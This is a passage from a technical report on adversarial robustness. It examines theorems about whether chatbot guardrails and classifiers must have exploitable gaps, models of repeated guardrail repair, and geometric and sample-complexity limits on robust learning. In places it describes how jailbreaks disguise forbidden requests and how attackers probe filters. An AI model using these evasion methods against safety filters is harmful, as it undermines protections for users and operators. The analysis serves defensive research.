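Goodfellow gives the example of a memorisation defence, in which the classifier stores every input and abstains when one is repeated. An attacker can therefore use a mistake only once. If he keeps trying new inputs, he gets wrong answers at the ordinary rate *r*, or about 200 in 10,000 attempts in the CIFAR-10 example, compared with 9,951 against the fixed classifier. If the classifier cannot abstain and the attacker wants a specific class, it can answer repeated inputs with a class chosen at random. With ten classes, a repeated input then gets the class he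 wants one time in ten.

This defence changes only the memory, not the rule for new inputs. The designer can describe the whole program, including how it uses its memory, before deployment. The designer can therefore still make a guarantee at that point, such as a limit on the expected number of wrong answers on a stream of new inputs. The repeated-mistake argument rules out only an imperfect classifier that ignores the inputs it has already received.

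The defence harms honest users when they send the same input. Goodfellow gives the example of a legitimate email sent to two people, whose mail programs each ask the server whether it is spam. The server abstains on the second query. If it treats abstentions as spam, a newsletter with 1,000 subscribers would reach only one of them. An attacker can add a little noise to each copy to avoid exact matches. The defender can respond by rejecting near matches as well, but this risks rejecting more honest mail. Goodfellow did not analyse these attacks and responses, and other researchers have since tested defences with memory.

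The defence fails if the attacker has a copy of the classifier. He can test inputs on the copy, which the real system doesn't record, until he has 10,000 different inputs that it misclassifies. At an error rate of 0.02 this takes about 500,000 tests. He then sends each of those inputs to the real system once, and it gets every one wrong. Goodfellow hoped for classifiers that update so unpredictably that a stolen copy soon goes out of date, but had no design for one. He expected that a working defence would also need to abstain on doubtful inputs, request correct labels when something looks suspicious, and limit the number of queries. A limit of ten queries a day would lengthen the average search in his example from seconds to five days, unless the attacker opens more accounts.

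### Vassilev's theorem about prompt filters

The repeated-mistake argument works only if the classifier makes at least one mistake. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025; published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026) offers a proof that every chatbot filter does. Companies use these filters, often called guardrails, to block prompts that ask for harmful material. A prompt that gets such material anyway is called a jailbreak, and a jailbreak that passes the filter is an evasion attack in this report's terms.

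Vassilev treats prompts as strings of any finite length, and a policy determines which of them are unacceptable. He first shows that the set of unacceptable prompts is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by putting a harmless request in front of it and telling the system to ignore that request. He then defines a checker that accepts a statement and a proposed proof only if the statement is true and the proof proves it. His main theorem is that for any such checker, there is a true statement, connected with the policy, that the checker won't accept with any proof. He concludes that for any policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it.

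The proof follows a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It uses the statement "every algorithm that outputs *x* is of length > *n*", where *x* is a forbidden prompt. Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. Because the set of forbidden prompts is infinite, the statement is true for infinitely many of them.

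Vassilev next describes a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs in order of length. When the checker accepts a proof that a particular prompt *x* cannot be output by any program of length *n* or less, the search program outputs *x* and stops. Only the number *n* varies in the search program, and writing it down takes about log₂ *n* bits, so for large *n* the whole program is much shorter than *n*. If it stopped, it would output a prompt that provably no program this short can output. It therefore never stops, and the checker accepts no proof of any of these true statements.

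This argument is sound as an account of what a checker can prove about program lengths. It does not support the conclusion about jailbreaks, because a filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Vassilev gives "*x* is an adversarial prompt" as an example of a statement the checker might assess, but the proof does not show that any such statement is unprovable.

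The search program also has to go through every forbidden prompt up to a given length and then move on to longer ones, so it needs a way to tell whether a prompt is forbidden. A program that can do that is already a perfect filter, so the proof assumes that a perfect filter exists, which its conclusion denies.

A filter that refuses everything is a simple counterexample to the conclusion. No forbidden prompt gets past it, even though some true statements about program length cannot be proved by any checker. This filter is useless, but useful filters can also be counterexamples. If a policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb", the forbidden set is infinite, and adding a harmless request to the front of a forbidden prompt, as Vassilev does, produces another forbidden prompt. A one-line program can still recognise the whole set and let every other prompt through. Similarly, a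 bank's chatbot might accept only 200 questions that its staff have checked and refuse everything else. If the staff made no mistakes, no forbidden prompt gets past this filter either.

For some policies, no filter can classify every prompt correctly. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If a policy forbids prompts that contain a program that stops, any filter that always reaches a decision must either let through a forbidden prompt or block an acceptable one. But the designer can choose which error to make, and a filter that blocks every prompt containing a program lets no forbidden prompt through, though it also refuses some harmless requests. Theorems of this kind therefore don't rule out a complete guarantee against forbidden prompts if the filter may refuse acceptable ones.

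Vassilev also has a version of the theorem for prompts of limited length, since real systems accept only so much text. In that case Γ is finite, and a list of all forbidden prompts would be a perfect filter. Nobody could compile the list, because there are about 10¹⁴³ prompts of 100 characters even if they use only lower-case letters and spaces. As Vassilev says, no organisation can test them all, but that is because resources are limited, not because of incompleteness.

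The proof of the finite version has two further problems. First, Vassilev allows that short programs may output every forbidden prompt, in which case the statement about program length is false for all of them. He counts the theorem as satisfied because no checker can prove a false statement, but the theorem requires a true one. Second, he again lets *n* grow, but a program can output any prompt by containing it. Once *n* exceeds the length of the longest such program, the statement is false for every prompt.

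His informal argument is more persuasive. He points out that language is ambiguous, so a request to show how people break bank encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief. Attackers can also hide a request in a poem, a role play or a picture made of keyboard symbols. He infers that a finite set of rules cannot cover unlimited disguises. A finite rule can cover infinitely many inputs, as the toy rule *s* ≥ 4 does, but nobody knows a comparable rule for harmful requests. For some prompts, even a careful judge would need to know who is asking.

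The proof does not involve training data, error rates or probability distributions, and Vassilev applies it to every system that computes. Even if it established that filters must have gaps, the result would also hold for hand-written filters, so it cannot show that learning causes the gaps.

### NIST's recommendations

Vassilev works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which announced the result in June 2026. NIST presented it as a proof that some prompt can always get past an AI system's guardrails, and as a reason to give up the "one and done" approach to security. In the announcement, Vassilev recommended that organisations employ red teams, which look for new attacks before real attackers find them, keep updating their guardrails against the attacks they discover, and plan for successful attacks by limiting the damage and recovering quickly. The aim is to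 make finding new attacks take more resources than attackers have.

These recommendations are sensible even without the theorem, because current filters make mistakes and attackers can look for them. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks succeeded against AI agents almost every time, and this result supports his advice better than the proof does.

### The defense trilemma

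Another recent proof concerns programs that rewrite a prompt before the AI model receives it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Defense Trilemma* that no such program can be continuous (similar prompts get similar rewrites), leave every safe prompt unchanged and make every result safe, all at once. They assume that prompts form a connected space, with no gaps between safe and unsafe ones, and that each prompt has a danger score that varies continuously. For example, suppose prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each number is its own danger score, and prompts below 0.5 are safe. The program must leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, and 0.5 is not safe. A program that replaces everything from 0.5 upwards with 0 avoids the problem because it is not continuous. A classifier that blocks prompts is not continuous either, since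 it treats two almost identical prompts differently if they lie on either side of its threshold. Bhatt and colleagues therefore exempt blocklists, discrete classifiers and systems that may reject an input. They also acknowledge that the basic result does little harm if behaviour exactly at the threshold is benign. Their stronger result, that a whole region of prompts remains unsafe, requires the danger score to rise steeply enough at the boundary.

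### How far repeated repair can go

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, accept Vassilev's conclusion about fixed guardrails and ask what a defender can achieve by updating them. Their model has a finite set of *N* possible attacks and proceeds in rounds. In each round, testers find each attack that still works with probability at least *e*. Before the next round, the defender blocks the attacks they found, and no later update makes those attacks work again.

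Under these assumptions, a given attack still works after *t* rounds with a probability of at most (1 − *e*)ᵗ. The chance that at least one of the *N* attacks still works cannot be larger than the sum of their separate chances, so it is at most

*N*(1 − *e*)ᵗ.

This approaches zero as *t* grows, so the defender eventually closes every gap. For *N* = 1,000 and *e* = 0.01, the bound on the average number of open attacks is 366 after 100 rounds and about 7 after 500. To be 95 per cent sure that none is left, the defender needs 1,000 × 0.99ᵗ to be at most 0.05, which takes 986 rounds. Majumdar and Chavan give a simpler, slightly more conservative formula, ln(*N*/0.05)/*e*, which gives 991.

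If *e* stays at 0.01, the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the number of attacks. With a million attacks instead of a thousand, the simpler formula gives 1,682 rounds. But keeping *e* at 0.01 with more attacks requires far more testing. If all of the attacks are open at the start, testers must find an average of at least 10 in the first round when there are 1,000, and at least 10,000 when there are a million. If the testers try only one randomly chosen attack per round, closing 1,000 gaps takes about 7,485 rounds on average.

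Random testing takes far fewer rounds when each repair also blocks similar attacks. Majumdar and Chavan consider attacks that fall into families, where finding one member lets the defender block the whole family. If the 1,000 attacks form 50 families of 20, random testing takes about 225 rounds on average instead of 7,485. Generalisation helps the defender here because each repair also blocks attacks that nobody has tested.

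The assumption that repairs last is harder to meet. A list of blocked prompts keeps every entry but doesn't cover paraphrases. Retraining a model may cover them but weaken its protection elsewhere, and Majumdar and Chavan cite evidence that further training can disrupt a model's safety behaviour. Repairs that sometimes fail are less of a problem if the failures do no damage. If half of all repairs work, the effective chance per round is 0.005 instead of 0.01, and the simpler formula gives 1,981 rounds.

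A defence that blocks every input would satisfy the model's assumptions and finish in one round. Majumdar and Chavan therefore propose testing every update on two growing sets of cases, attacks it must block and harmless prompts it must let through. These tests rule out blocking everything, but they check only the harmless prompts in the set.

The number of rounds in the model does not measure harm, which depends on how many attacks succeed during each round. In Goodfellow's example, an attacker finds a mistake on his fiftieth query on average. If he can repeat that query five times before the defender repairs the mistake, he gets 6 wrong answers in 55 queries, or 11 per cent. If he can repeat it 100 times, he gets 101 in 150, or 67 per cent. Majumdar and Chavan acknowledge that even an immediate repair comes too late for the first victim when the defender learns of an attack only because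 it succeeded.

Once the defender has closed every gap in a finite set of attacks, the guardrails at that point are a fixed defence with no gap in that set. Majumdar and Chavan prove from this that repeated updates cannot succeed on a finite set if every available defence must miss something in it. The two theorems can both hold only if they concern different sets of attacks or different kinds of defence. In the finite model, the defender needs updates because he does not know all the attacks at the start. If he knew them, he could deploy the final version on the first day and never update it.

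This changes if the set of attacks is infinite, for example because the system accepts longer and longer conversations. Suppose the attacks are *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on, and the defender blocks them in order, one per round. Every attack is eventually blocked, but after *n* rounds *x*ₙ₊₁ still works, so an attacker who can work out which attack comes next always has one to use. The same holds whenever each repair covers only finitely many attacks, because finitely many such repairs cannot cover an infinite set. A repair that covers infinitely many attacks, as a rule like *s* ≥ 4 does, could block all the remaining ones.

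Since some attacks may always remain possible, Majumdar and Chavan also ask when an attacker would stop looking for them. They model this as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a budget and the attacker responds. The defender finds gaps at one rate and repairs successful attacks at another. The attacker gives up once the product of the two rates reaches a threshold, which rises with the value of a successful attack and falls with the cost of searching. In their example, the threshold is 4, so the attacker succeeds half the time when both rates are 1 but does not try when both are 2. The numbers do not come from real attacks, but the model formalizes NIST's aim of making attacks too expensive. A defender in the model may also rationally stop short of that aim if deterring the attacker would cost more than the expected damage.

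## Proofs that errors lie close to most inputs, checked against real data

An attacker who has to get a particular message or image past a classifier needs a mistake close to that input. Several proofs from 2018 and 2019 show that if inputs have many features and follow certain distributions, almost every input has a mistake nearby, even if the classifier rarely errs. The proofs rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost all the probability lies close to any region that has a reasonable share of it. The distance is usually L2, the straight-line distance.

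### How close a rare error is

Suppose each input is a list of *d* numbers, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The classifier gets a share *p* of inputs wrong, which make up its error region. The shape of that region determines how many inputs lie within a distance *e* of it.

The easiest shape to work out is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Say the classifier errs whenever the first number exceeds *t*. If Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*, then *p* = Φ(−*t*), so *t* = −Φ⁻¹(*p*). An input is within *e* of the error region if its first number exceeds *t* − *e*, and the probability of that is Φ(*e* − *t*), or

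Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) + *e*).

By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, no region with the same probability as a half-space has fewer inputs near it. The formula for a half-space is therefore a lower bound for any error region. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) builds on this inequality, which is related to the older result that a circle has the shortest boundary of all flat shapes with the same area.

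For *p* = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is −2.33. With *e* = 3 the bound is Φ(0.67), so at least 75 per cent of inputs have an error within distance 3. The bound does not depend on *d*, but the typical length of an input grows as √*d*. A distance of 3 is three standard deviations, which is large in one dimension but small compared with a typical input when *d* is large. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. A normally distributed input of that size has a length of about 55, so a change of length 3 is about 5 per cent of it.

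| Error rate *p* | Inputs within distance 3 of an error, at least | Distance that reaches half of all inputs, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 96% | 1.28 |
| 1 in 100 | 75% | 2.33 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 24% | 3.72 |
| 1 in a million | 4% | 4.75 |

The distance in the last column grows slowly as the error rate falls. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000, from one in a hundred inputs to one in a million, only doubles it.

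*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies the inequality to photographs with added noise. The result holds for real photographs, which do not follow a normal distribution, because only the noise has to be normal. If someone adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to every number in a photograph, and the classifier misclassifies 1 per cent of the noisy copies, then at least half of the copies lie within 2.33σ of an error, whereas the noise itself has a length of about 55σ. The result applies only to the noisy copies, and the clean photograph may be farther from an error than they are.

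### Theorems about imperfect classifiers

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task in which a classifier has to tell apart two concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3. If it misclassifies a share *p* of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about −Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*n*, where *n* is the number of dimensions. This distance is greatest when the errors form a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. In 500 dimensions, a cap covering 1 per cent of the sphere begins only 0.10 from the equator, and nearly all points lie near the equator. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

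They also trained a neural network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no mistakes on 20 million test points, yet a search along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For any classifier with an error rate of one in 10 million, the formula gives a maximum average distance of 0.23, so the network's errors were not much closer than they would have to be at that error rate.

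The theorem does not constrain a classifier with no errors, and this task has one. Comparing the input's length with 1.15 always gives the right class, and no change smaller than 0.15 affects the answer. Gilmer and colleagues also obtained a perfect classifier by training a simple network whose class boundary is an ellipsoid. This network is correct if its 500 coefficients all lie between 0.59 and 1. When they trained it on a constant supply of new points, all of them did. When they trained it on one million points, most of the coefficients were wrong, although they found no errors in another 20 million test points. Limited data caused these errors, not learning as such. The training method also mattered. When they started the network from a perfect solution and trained it further, its average loss improved, but within 1,000 steps their attack could find errors.

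Other methods need less data on the same spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes one that makes almost no errors, even under attack, after training on a modest number of points. It uses the distances between points. Two random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always about √2 times the radius apart, which is 1.41 on the inner sphere and 1.84 on the outer one.

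Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, define α(*b*) as the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than *b* from a region containing at least half of all inputs. They prove that in any concentrated space, more than half of all inputs lie within *b* of an error if the classifier's error rate is greater than α(*b*).

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at least half of the inputs were farther than *b* from every error. Those inputs would form a region with at least half of the probability, so at most a share α(*b*) of all inputs could be farther than *b* from it. The errors make up more than α(*b*), so at least one error would be within *b* of the region, which contradicts the supposition. More than half of the inputs therefore lie within *b* of an error, and applying the definition of α again to these inputs shows that nearly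 all inputs lie within some larger distance of an error.

This theorem also covers inputs with *n* independent features when the distance is L0, the number of features changed. The share of these inputs that lie more than *b* changes from a region of probability *p* is at most exp(−*b*²/*n*)/*p*. With 10,000 features and an error rate of 1 per cent, 231 changes are enough to reach an error from half of all inputs, and 304 from 99 per cent. With 100 features, half of the inputs may need as many as 24 changes, a much larger share of the features. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker can also find these errors in reasonable (polynomial) computing time, unless they are extremely rare. However, the words in a real email are not independent, and a spammer cannot change all of them freely.

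Dohmatob (2019), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, extended the result to distributions that satisfy Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality. These include normal distributions, uniform distributions on spheres and smooth transformations of either. Each class has a noise level σ, which for independent normal features is their standard deviation. If a classifier misclassifies a share *p* of a class, the result limits its accuracy on that class under attack once the budget exceeds σ√(2 ln(1/*p*)). For *p* = 0.01, this threshold is 3.03σ, and the accuracy is below 5 per cent at a budget of 5.5σ. The exact formula for the normal distribution gives 4.0σ for the same accuracy, so the more general bound is somewhat looser.

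Dohmatob also states a version for L∞, which is wrong. It claims that the necessary change to each feature shrinks as 1/√*n*. Suppose that a class has 3,072 independent normal features with a standard deviation of 1, and that the classifier errs whenever the first feature exceeds 2.33. By the formula, accuracy under attack is at most about 4 per cent for an L∞ budget of 0.1. But the attacker can raise the first feature by only 0.1, so the accuracy is actually 98.7 per cent. The mistake is to assume that an L2 change can always be spread evenly over the features, when the nearest error may require a large change to a single one. In the same paper's MNIST experiment, a network that recognised 98 per cent of handwritten digits lost accuracy slowly and then sharply as the budget grew. This gives the theorem little support, because the experiment used L∞.

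Like the repeated-mistake argument, these theorems apply to any rule that makes mistakes, learned or not. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that image-recognition networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, are vulnerable. The proof also uses concentration, but on the set of all rotations of a *d*-dimensional space.

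### Theorems about class boundaries

Fawzi and colleagues count an attack as successful if it changes the classifier's output, whether or not the new output is wrong, so their theorem also covers perfect classifiers. They assume that a smooth generator produces every image from a list of *d* independent, normally distributed numbers. Smooth means that a change of length *e* in the list changes the image by at most *L* times *e*. If no class has more than half of the images, a change of length 2*L* to the image is enough to move at least 83 per cent of them into a different class. After scaling, a typical image has length about √*d*. With *L* = 1, this change is about 20 per cent of the image's length for *d* = 100 and 2 per cent for *d* = 10,000.

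More classes make the problem worse, because each class then has more boundary relative to its size. A change of length 1 in the list of numbers can move at least 68 per cent of images into another class when there are two equal classes, and at least 89 per cent when there are ten.

For a perfect classifier, the theorem shows that most images lie close to images of another class, not that evasion attacks exist. Fawzi and colleagues recognised that this would also apply to human vision. They concluded that if small changes cannot fool people, natural images do not come from a smooth generator with many dimensions. One reason to doubt such a generator is that a continuous one cannot leave a gap between classes. The list of numbers that produces a cat can change gradually into the list that produces a dog, and the class of the image has to switch somewhere along the way.

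Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped the generator and assumed only that no class is packed too tightly into the space of possible images. With every pixel value between 0 and 1, the space is a cube with one dimension per value. Let *U* be the highest density of a class, compared with an even spread over the whole cube. For any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, the share of its inputs that are misclassified or lie within *e* of an input with a different output is at least

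1 − *U* exp(−2π*e*²)/(2π*e*).

If two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, *U* is 2, and the share is over 99.9 per cent for *e* = 1. This is a small change, since a typical point in the cube has a length of 32 in 3,072 dimensions. However, the result depends heavily on *U*. If a class is instead spread evenly over a smaller cube, where every value is between 0 and 0.5, its density is 2 to the power of 3,072. The formula then gives no guarantee for changes shorter than about 18.4, and a typical input in the smaller cube has a length of only 16, so the theorem is useless in practice for such a class.

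The bound is also weak for L∞, which researchers use in many image experiments. If a classifier's boundary depends on a single pixel value, an L∞ change of 0.03 can alter the classification only of inputs whose value for that pixel is within 0.03 of the boundary. If that pixel's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, these are 6 per cent of inputs, however many other pixels there are. Shafahi and colleagues observe that such examples nearly match their bound, so a better proof would not strengthen it much.

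They also point out that a classifier can escape the theorem by abstaining, because it then needs to classify only a tiny part of the cube. An attacker could still push inputs into the part where it abstains.

### A distribution that forces a choice

In *There Is No Free Lunch in Adversarial Robustness*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task on which no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Dohmatob restates it with two equally common classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the class 70 per cent of the time and the opposite class otherwise. Many weak features are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η for class +1 and −η for class −1, where η is a small number.

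With 1,000 weak features and η = 0.1, each weak feature alone predicts the class correctly 54 per cent of the time. The sign of their average is right 99.9 per cent of the time, because averaging cancels most of the noise and leaves a standard deviation of 0.03. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.2 can move the expected average from 0.1 to −0.1, which makes the sign wrong 99.9 per cent of the time.

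Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier has this problem. If its ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its accuracy against L∞ perturbations of up to 2η is at most 7δ/3. The attacker leaves the strong feature alone and shifts every weak feature by 2η towards the other class, which gives the weak features exactly that class's distribution. An attacked input with a correct strong feature then looks like an ordinary input of the other class with a misleading one. An accurate classifier assigns the ordinary input to that other class, so it misclassifies the attacked input. The strong feature is correct in 70 per cent of inputs and misleading in 30 per cent, which gives the factor of 7/3.

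A classifier that is right 99 per cent of the time on ordinary inputs can be right at most 2.3 per cent of the time under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 70 per cent of the time with or without an attack. Its accuracy under attack is the highest the theorem allows, since 7/3 times its error rate of 0.3 is 0.7.

The trade-off exists because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the attacker's budget is large enough to make the weak features of one class look like those of the other. The attacker cannot usefully change the strong feature, so if it were always right, a classifier could use it alone and make no errors, with or without an attacker.

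The proof also assumes that an attacked input keeps its original label, even though a judge who saw only the features could not tell that input from a genuine member of the other class. The attack therefore counts as evasion only if the true label depends on something besides the features, such as the physical object they describe.

### Measurements on images

To test whether these results apply to real data, Gilmer and colleagues looked for an error region in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, that would be as far as possible from most images. They chose the region containing the 1 per cent of images farthest along the direction in which the images vary most. The average distance from an image to this region was 6.59. A convolutional network they trained had a similar error rate, 0.7 per cent, but the average distance from an image to the nearest error was only 1.3.

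A theorem that relies only on an error rate of 1 per cent therefore cannot prove that errors in MNIST lie closer than 6.59 on average. The network's errors were much closer than the geometry of the data requires. Another network, trained on attacked images, had an error rate of 1.4 per cent and an estimated average distance of 5.0 to the nearest error. That estimate is probably too high, because an attack may miss the nearest error, but it suggests that a network can become more robust without making fewer ordinary mistakes.

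How far most images are from an error depends on where the errors are as well as how many there are. MNIST images vary mostly along about 100 directions, and an error region at the end of one of the directions with the most variation can be far from most images. When Gilmer and colleagues cut across a direction with little variation, the region beyond the cut contained only 0.01 per cent of images but was on average 0.084 away from an image.

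Fawzi and colleagues compared their bound with trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They trained a generator on each set and estimated its smoothness. The table gives the size of change enough to alter the output for a quarter of images, as a share of the average image length.

| Data and classifier | Ordinary error | Change needed | Upper limit from the theorem |
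|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, small network | 11% | 0.39% | 36% |
| SVHN, large network | 4.2% | 1.4% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10, large network | 3.9% | 0.02% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, large network trained on attacked images | 16.0% | 0.20% | 10% |

Even the last classifier failed at changes 50 times smaller than the theorem's limit. Fawzi and colleagues thought this limit was probably too high, because they had to estimate smoothness cautiously. The limit also applies to generated images, which may differ from real photographs. But with a gap this large, the theorem leaves most of the classifiers' weakness unexplained.

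Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST images to test whether having more dimensions makes images easier to attack. Replacing each pixel with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels gives an image four times as many dimensions and doubles its length as a vector. They proved that the change needed to fool every possible classifier also doubles, so the larger images are no easier to attack relative to their length. But networks with ordinary training were less robust on the larger images, which Shafahi and colleagues attributed to the training. For networks trained on attacked images, the change needed came close to doubling, as predicted.

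They then compared enlarged MNIST images, which have 3,136 dimensions, with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. Attacks worked far better on CIFAR-10 despite the similar size. They attribute this to photographs being more varied and so less densely packed, which lowers *U* and strengthens the theorem. This is plausible, but they did not measure *U* for either data set, and CIFAR-10 is harder to classify even without an attacker.

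*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) presents a general method for estimating how far concentration limits robustness on a given data set. For a chosen error rate and perturbation budget, the method looks for a region that contains at least that share of inputs and has as few inputs as possible within the budget's distance. The share of inputs in the region or within that distance of it is the lowest robust error that concentration permits. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the robust error of the best trained classifiers was much higher than this limit in most settings. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) simplifies the search by considering only half-spaces, and analyzes how many samples the estimate needs.

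Such a search has to be restricted to simple shapes, because otherwise it could draw a tiny ball around each of 1 per cent of the sampled images. Together, those balls would contain 1 per cent of the sample but almost none of the images that the classifier will later be given. The restricted search may miss a region with even fewer inputs near it, so, apart from sampling error, the true limit on robust error can be lower than the estimate but not higher. The estimates are good evidence that concentration leaves room for better classifiers, but they cannot prove that errors must lie close to most images.

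Tests on real data are also uninformative about very rare errors. A test set of 10,000 images will have about 100 in a region with a probability of 1 per cent, but probably none in a region with a probability of one in a million. Even when the tests find a suitable region for errors, nobody knows whether a training method could confine a network's mistakes to it. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* concludes that either image classifiers can still become more robust or something other than concentration explains why they are not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a more recent text on deep learning theory, likewise concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone probably does not explain attacks on practical classifiers.

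The trade-off described by Tsipras and colleagues requires classes that overlap once the attacker has used the budget. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) compared the distances between images of different classes in real data sets with the budgets that researchers usually allow, and found that the classes are separated. If every two images of different classes are more than twice the budget apart, a classifier that picks the class of the nearest possible image is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Yang and colleagues concluded that these data sets involve no inherent trade-off.

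Separation between classes is consistent with the concentration theorems. It guarantees that a robust classifier exists, and the theorems limit the robustness of any classifier that makes some errors. The two spheres, for example, are separated, but a classifier that errs on 1 per cent of the inner sphere has errors close to most points on that sphere.

A finite sample can overstate the separation, because adding images can reduce the smallest distance between two classes but never increase it. If one cat in a million looks almost exactly like a dog, a set of 50,000 photographs will probably not include it. Such images would matter little for robust error, because they are rare, but they would break a complete guarantee.

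Yang and colleagues attributed the loss of accuracy in robust networks to the training methods. Some methods allow the output to change too quickly near the data, and others produce networks that do less well on new images than on the training images. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, improved the results on new images. But even when a robust classifier exists, an algorithm may not be able to find it from the examples available. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) demonstrates this with a family of tasks where ordinary accuracy is easy to learn and robust accuracy is not.

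## What robust learning costs in examples and computation

Whether a robust classifier exists, how many examples it takes to identify one, and how much computation it takes to find or check one are separate questions. Even if a robust classifier exists, the training examples may not be enough to identify it, as with the ten messages in the toy spam example. When they are enough, finding the classifier may still take more computation than any computer can do. A buyer of a trained model also has to check its robustness without having seen the training.

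### Accuracy from one example, robustness from many

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which one example is enough for accuracy but not for robustness. The task has two equally common classes, +1 and −1, and *d* features. Feature *i* equals θᵢ in class +1 and −θᵢ in class −1, plus independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The learner does not know the θᵢ, whose typical size is 1.

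Suppose there are 10,000 features, every θᵢ is 1 or −1, and σ is 5. A single feature then predicts the class correctly only 58 per cent of the time. But a learner with one labelled example can estimate every θᵢ by multiplying the example by its label. To classify a new input, it multiplies each feature by the matching estimate, adds the products and takes the sign of the sum. For an input of class +1, the sum has an average of 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier errs about once in 17,000 inputs.

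An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.5, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, can make the classifier wrong on almost every input. The estimates are mostly noise and average about 4.1 in magnitude, so the attacker can lower the sum by about 20,300. If the learner knew the θᵢ exactly, the same attack would lower the mean of the sum from 10,000 to 5,000. The standard deviation would be only 500, so the classifier would make almost no mistakes. A robust classifier therefore exists, and the learner can approach it by averaging more examples.

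| Training examples | Ordinary error | Error with a budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | practically none | 44% |
| 10 | practically none | 0.5% |
| 25 | practically none | practically none |

Schmidt and colleagues proved that averaging needs at most a constant times ε²√*d* examples when the budget ε is at most 0.25 and σ grows as the fourth root of *d*. They also proved that no other algorithm can succeed with far fewer, because the robust error of any classifier learned from fewer than about ε²√*d*/log *d* examples is close to one half.

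The proof depends on what a learner can infer about θ from the examples. With few examples, its best guess for each θᵢ is close to zero. If every guess is smaller than the budget, the attacker can subtract the guesses from inputs of class +1 and add them to inputs of class −1. Given what the learner knows, the two classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. This one change per class works against every learning algorithm.

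The bound is loose at moderate sizes. For the 10,000 features above, the exact formula gives no useful limit even with a single training example. With 100 million features, a σ of 50 and a budget of 0.5, it shows that no algorithm trained on 16 examples can do much better than guessing, while averaging needs about 500 examples.

The number of extra examples that robustness requires also depends on the kind of data. In a second task from the same paper, every feature is either +1 or −1. A classifier can undo any change smaller than 1 by rounding each feature, so one example is again enough, with or without an attacker. Linear classifiers cannot round and still need many more examples. The pixels of MNIST digits are nearly black or white, and adding a rounding step to a network reduced the number of images it needed for robustness. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the same step made no significant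 difference. A network that Schmidt and colleagues trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images classified all of its training images correctly under attack, but only 47 per cent of the test images, compared with about 87 per cent without an attack. This gap suggests that the training set was too small for that method, but it does not show how many photographs would be enough.

Some of the extra examples do not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split robust error into a part for ordinary mistakes and a part for outputs that change under attack. Measuring the second part takes no labels, so a spam filter's designers could reduce it with unlabeled mail. However, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved for both kinds of task that additional examples can at first widen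 the difference between the errors of robust and ordinary training on unaltered inputs.

### Learning a rule from outside the family

The results for these two tasks assume a particular distribution of inputs. A more general theory addresses how many examples are enough for any distribution, once the designer has chosen a family of candidate rules. For ordinary learning, that number depends on the family's VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. The rules "spam if *s* ≥ *t*", with any threshold *t*, have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give a single message either label but cannot label one message spam and another with more sales phrases legitimate. If the VC dimension is finite, a learner with enough examples can pick a rule from the family that is nearly as accurate as the best one.

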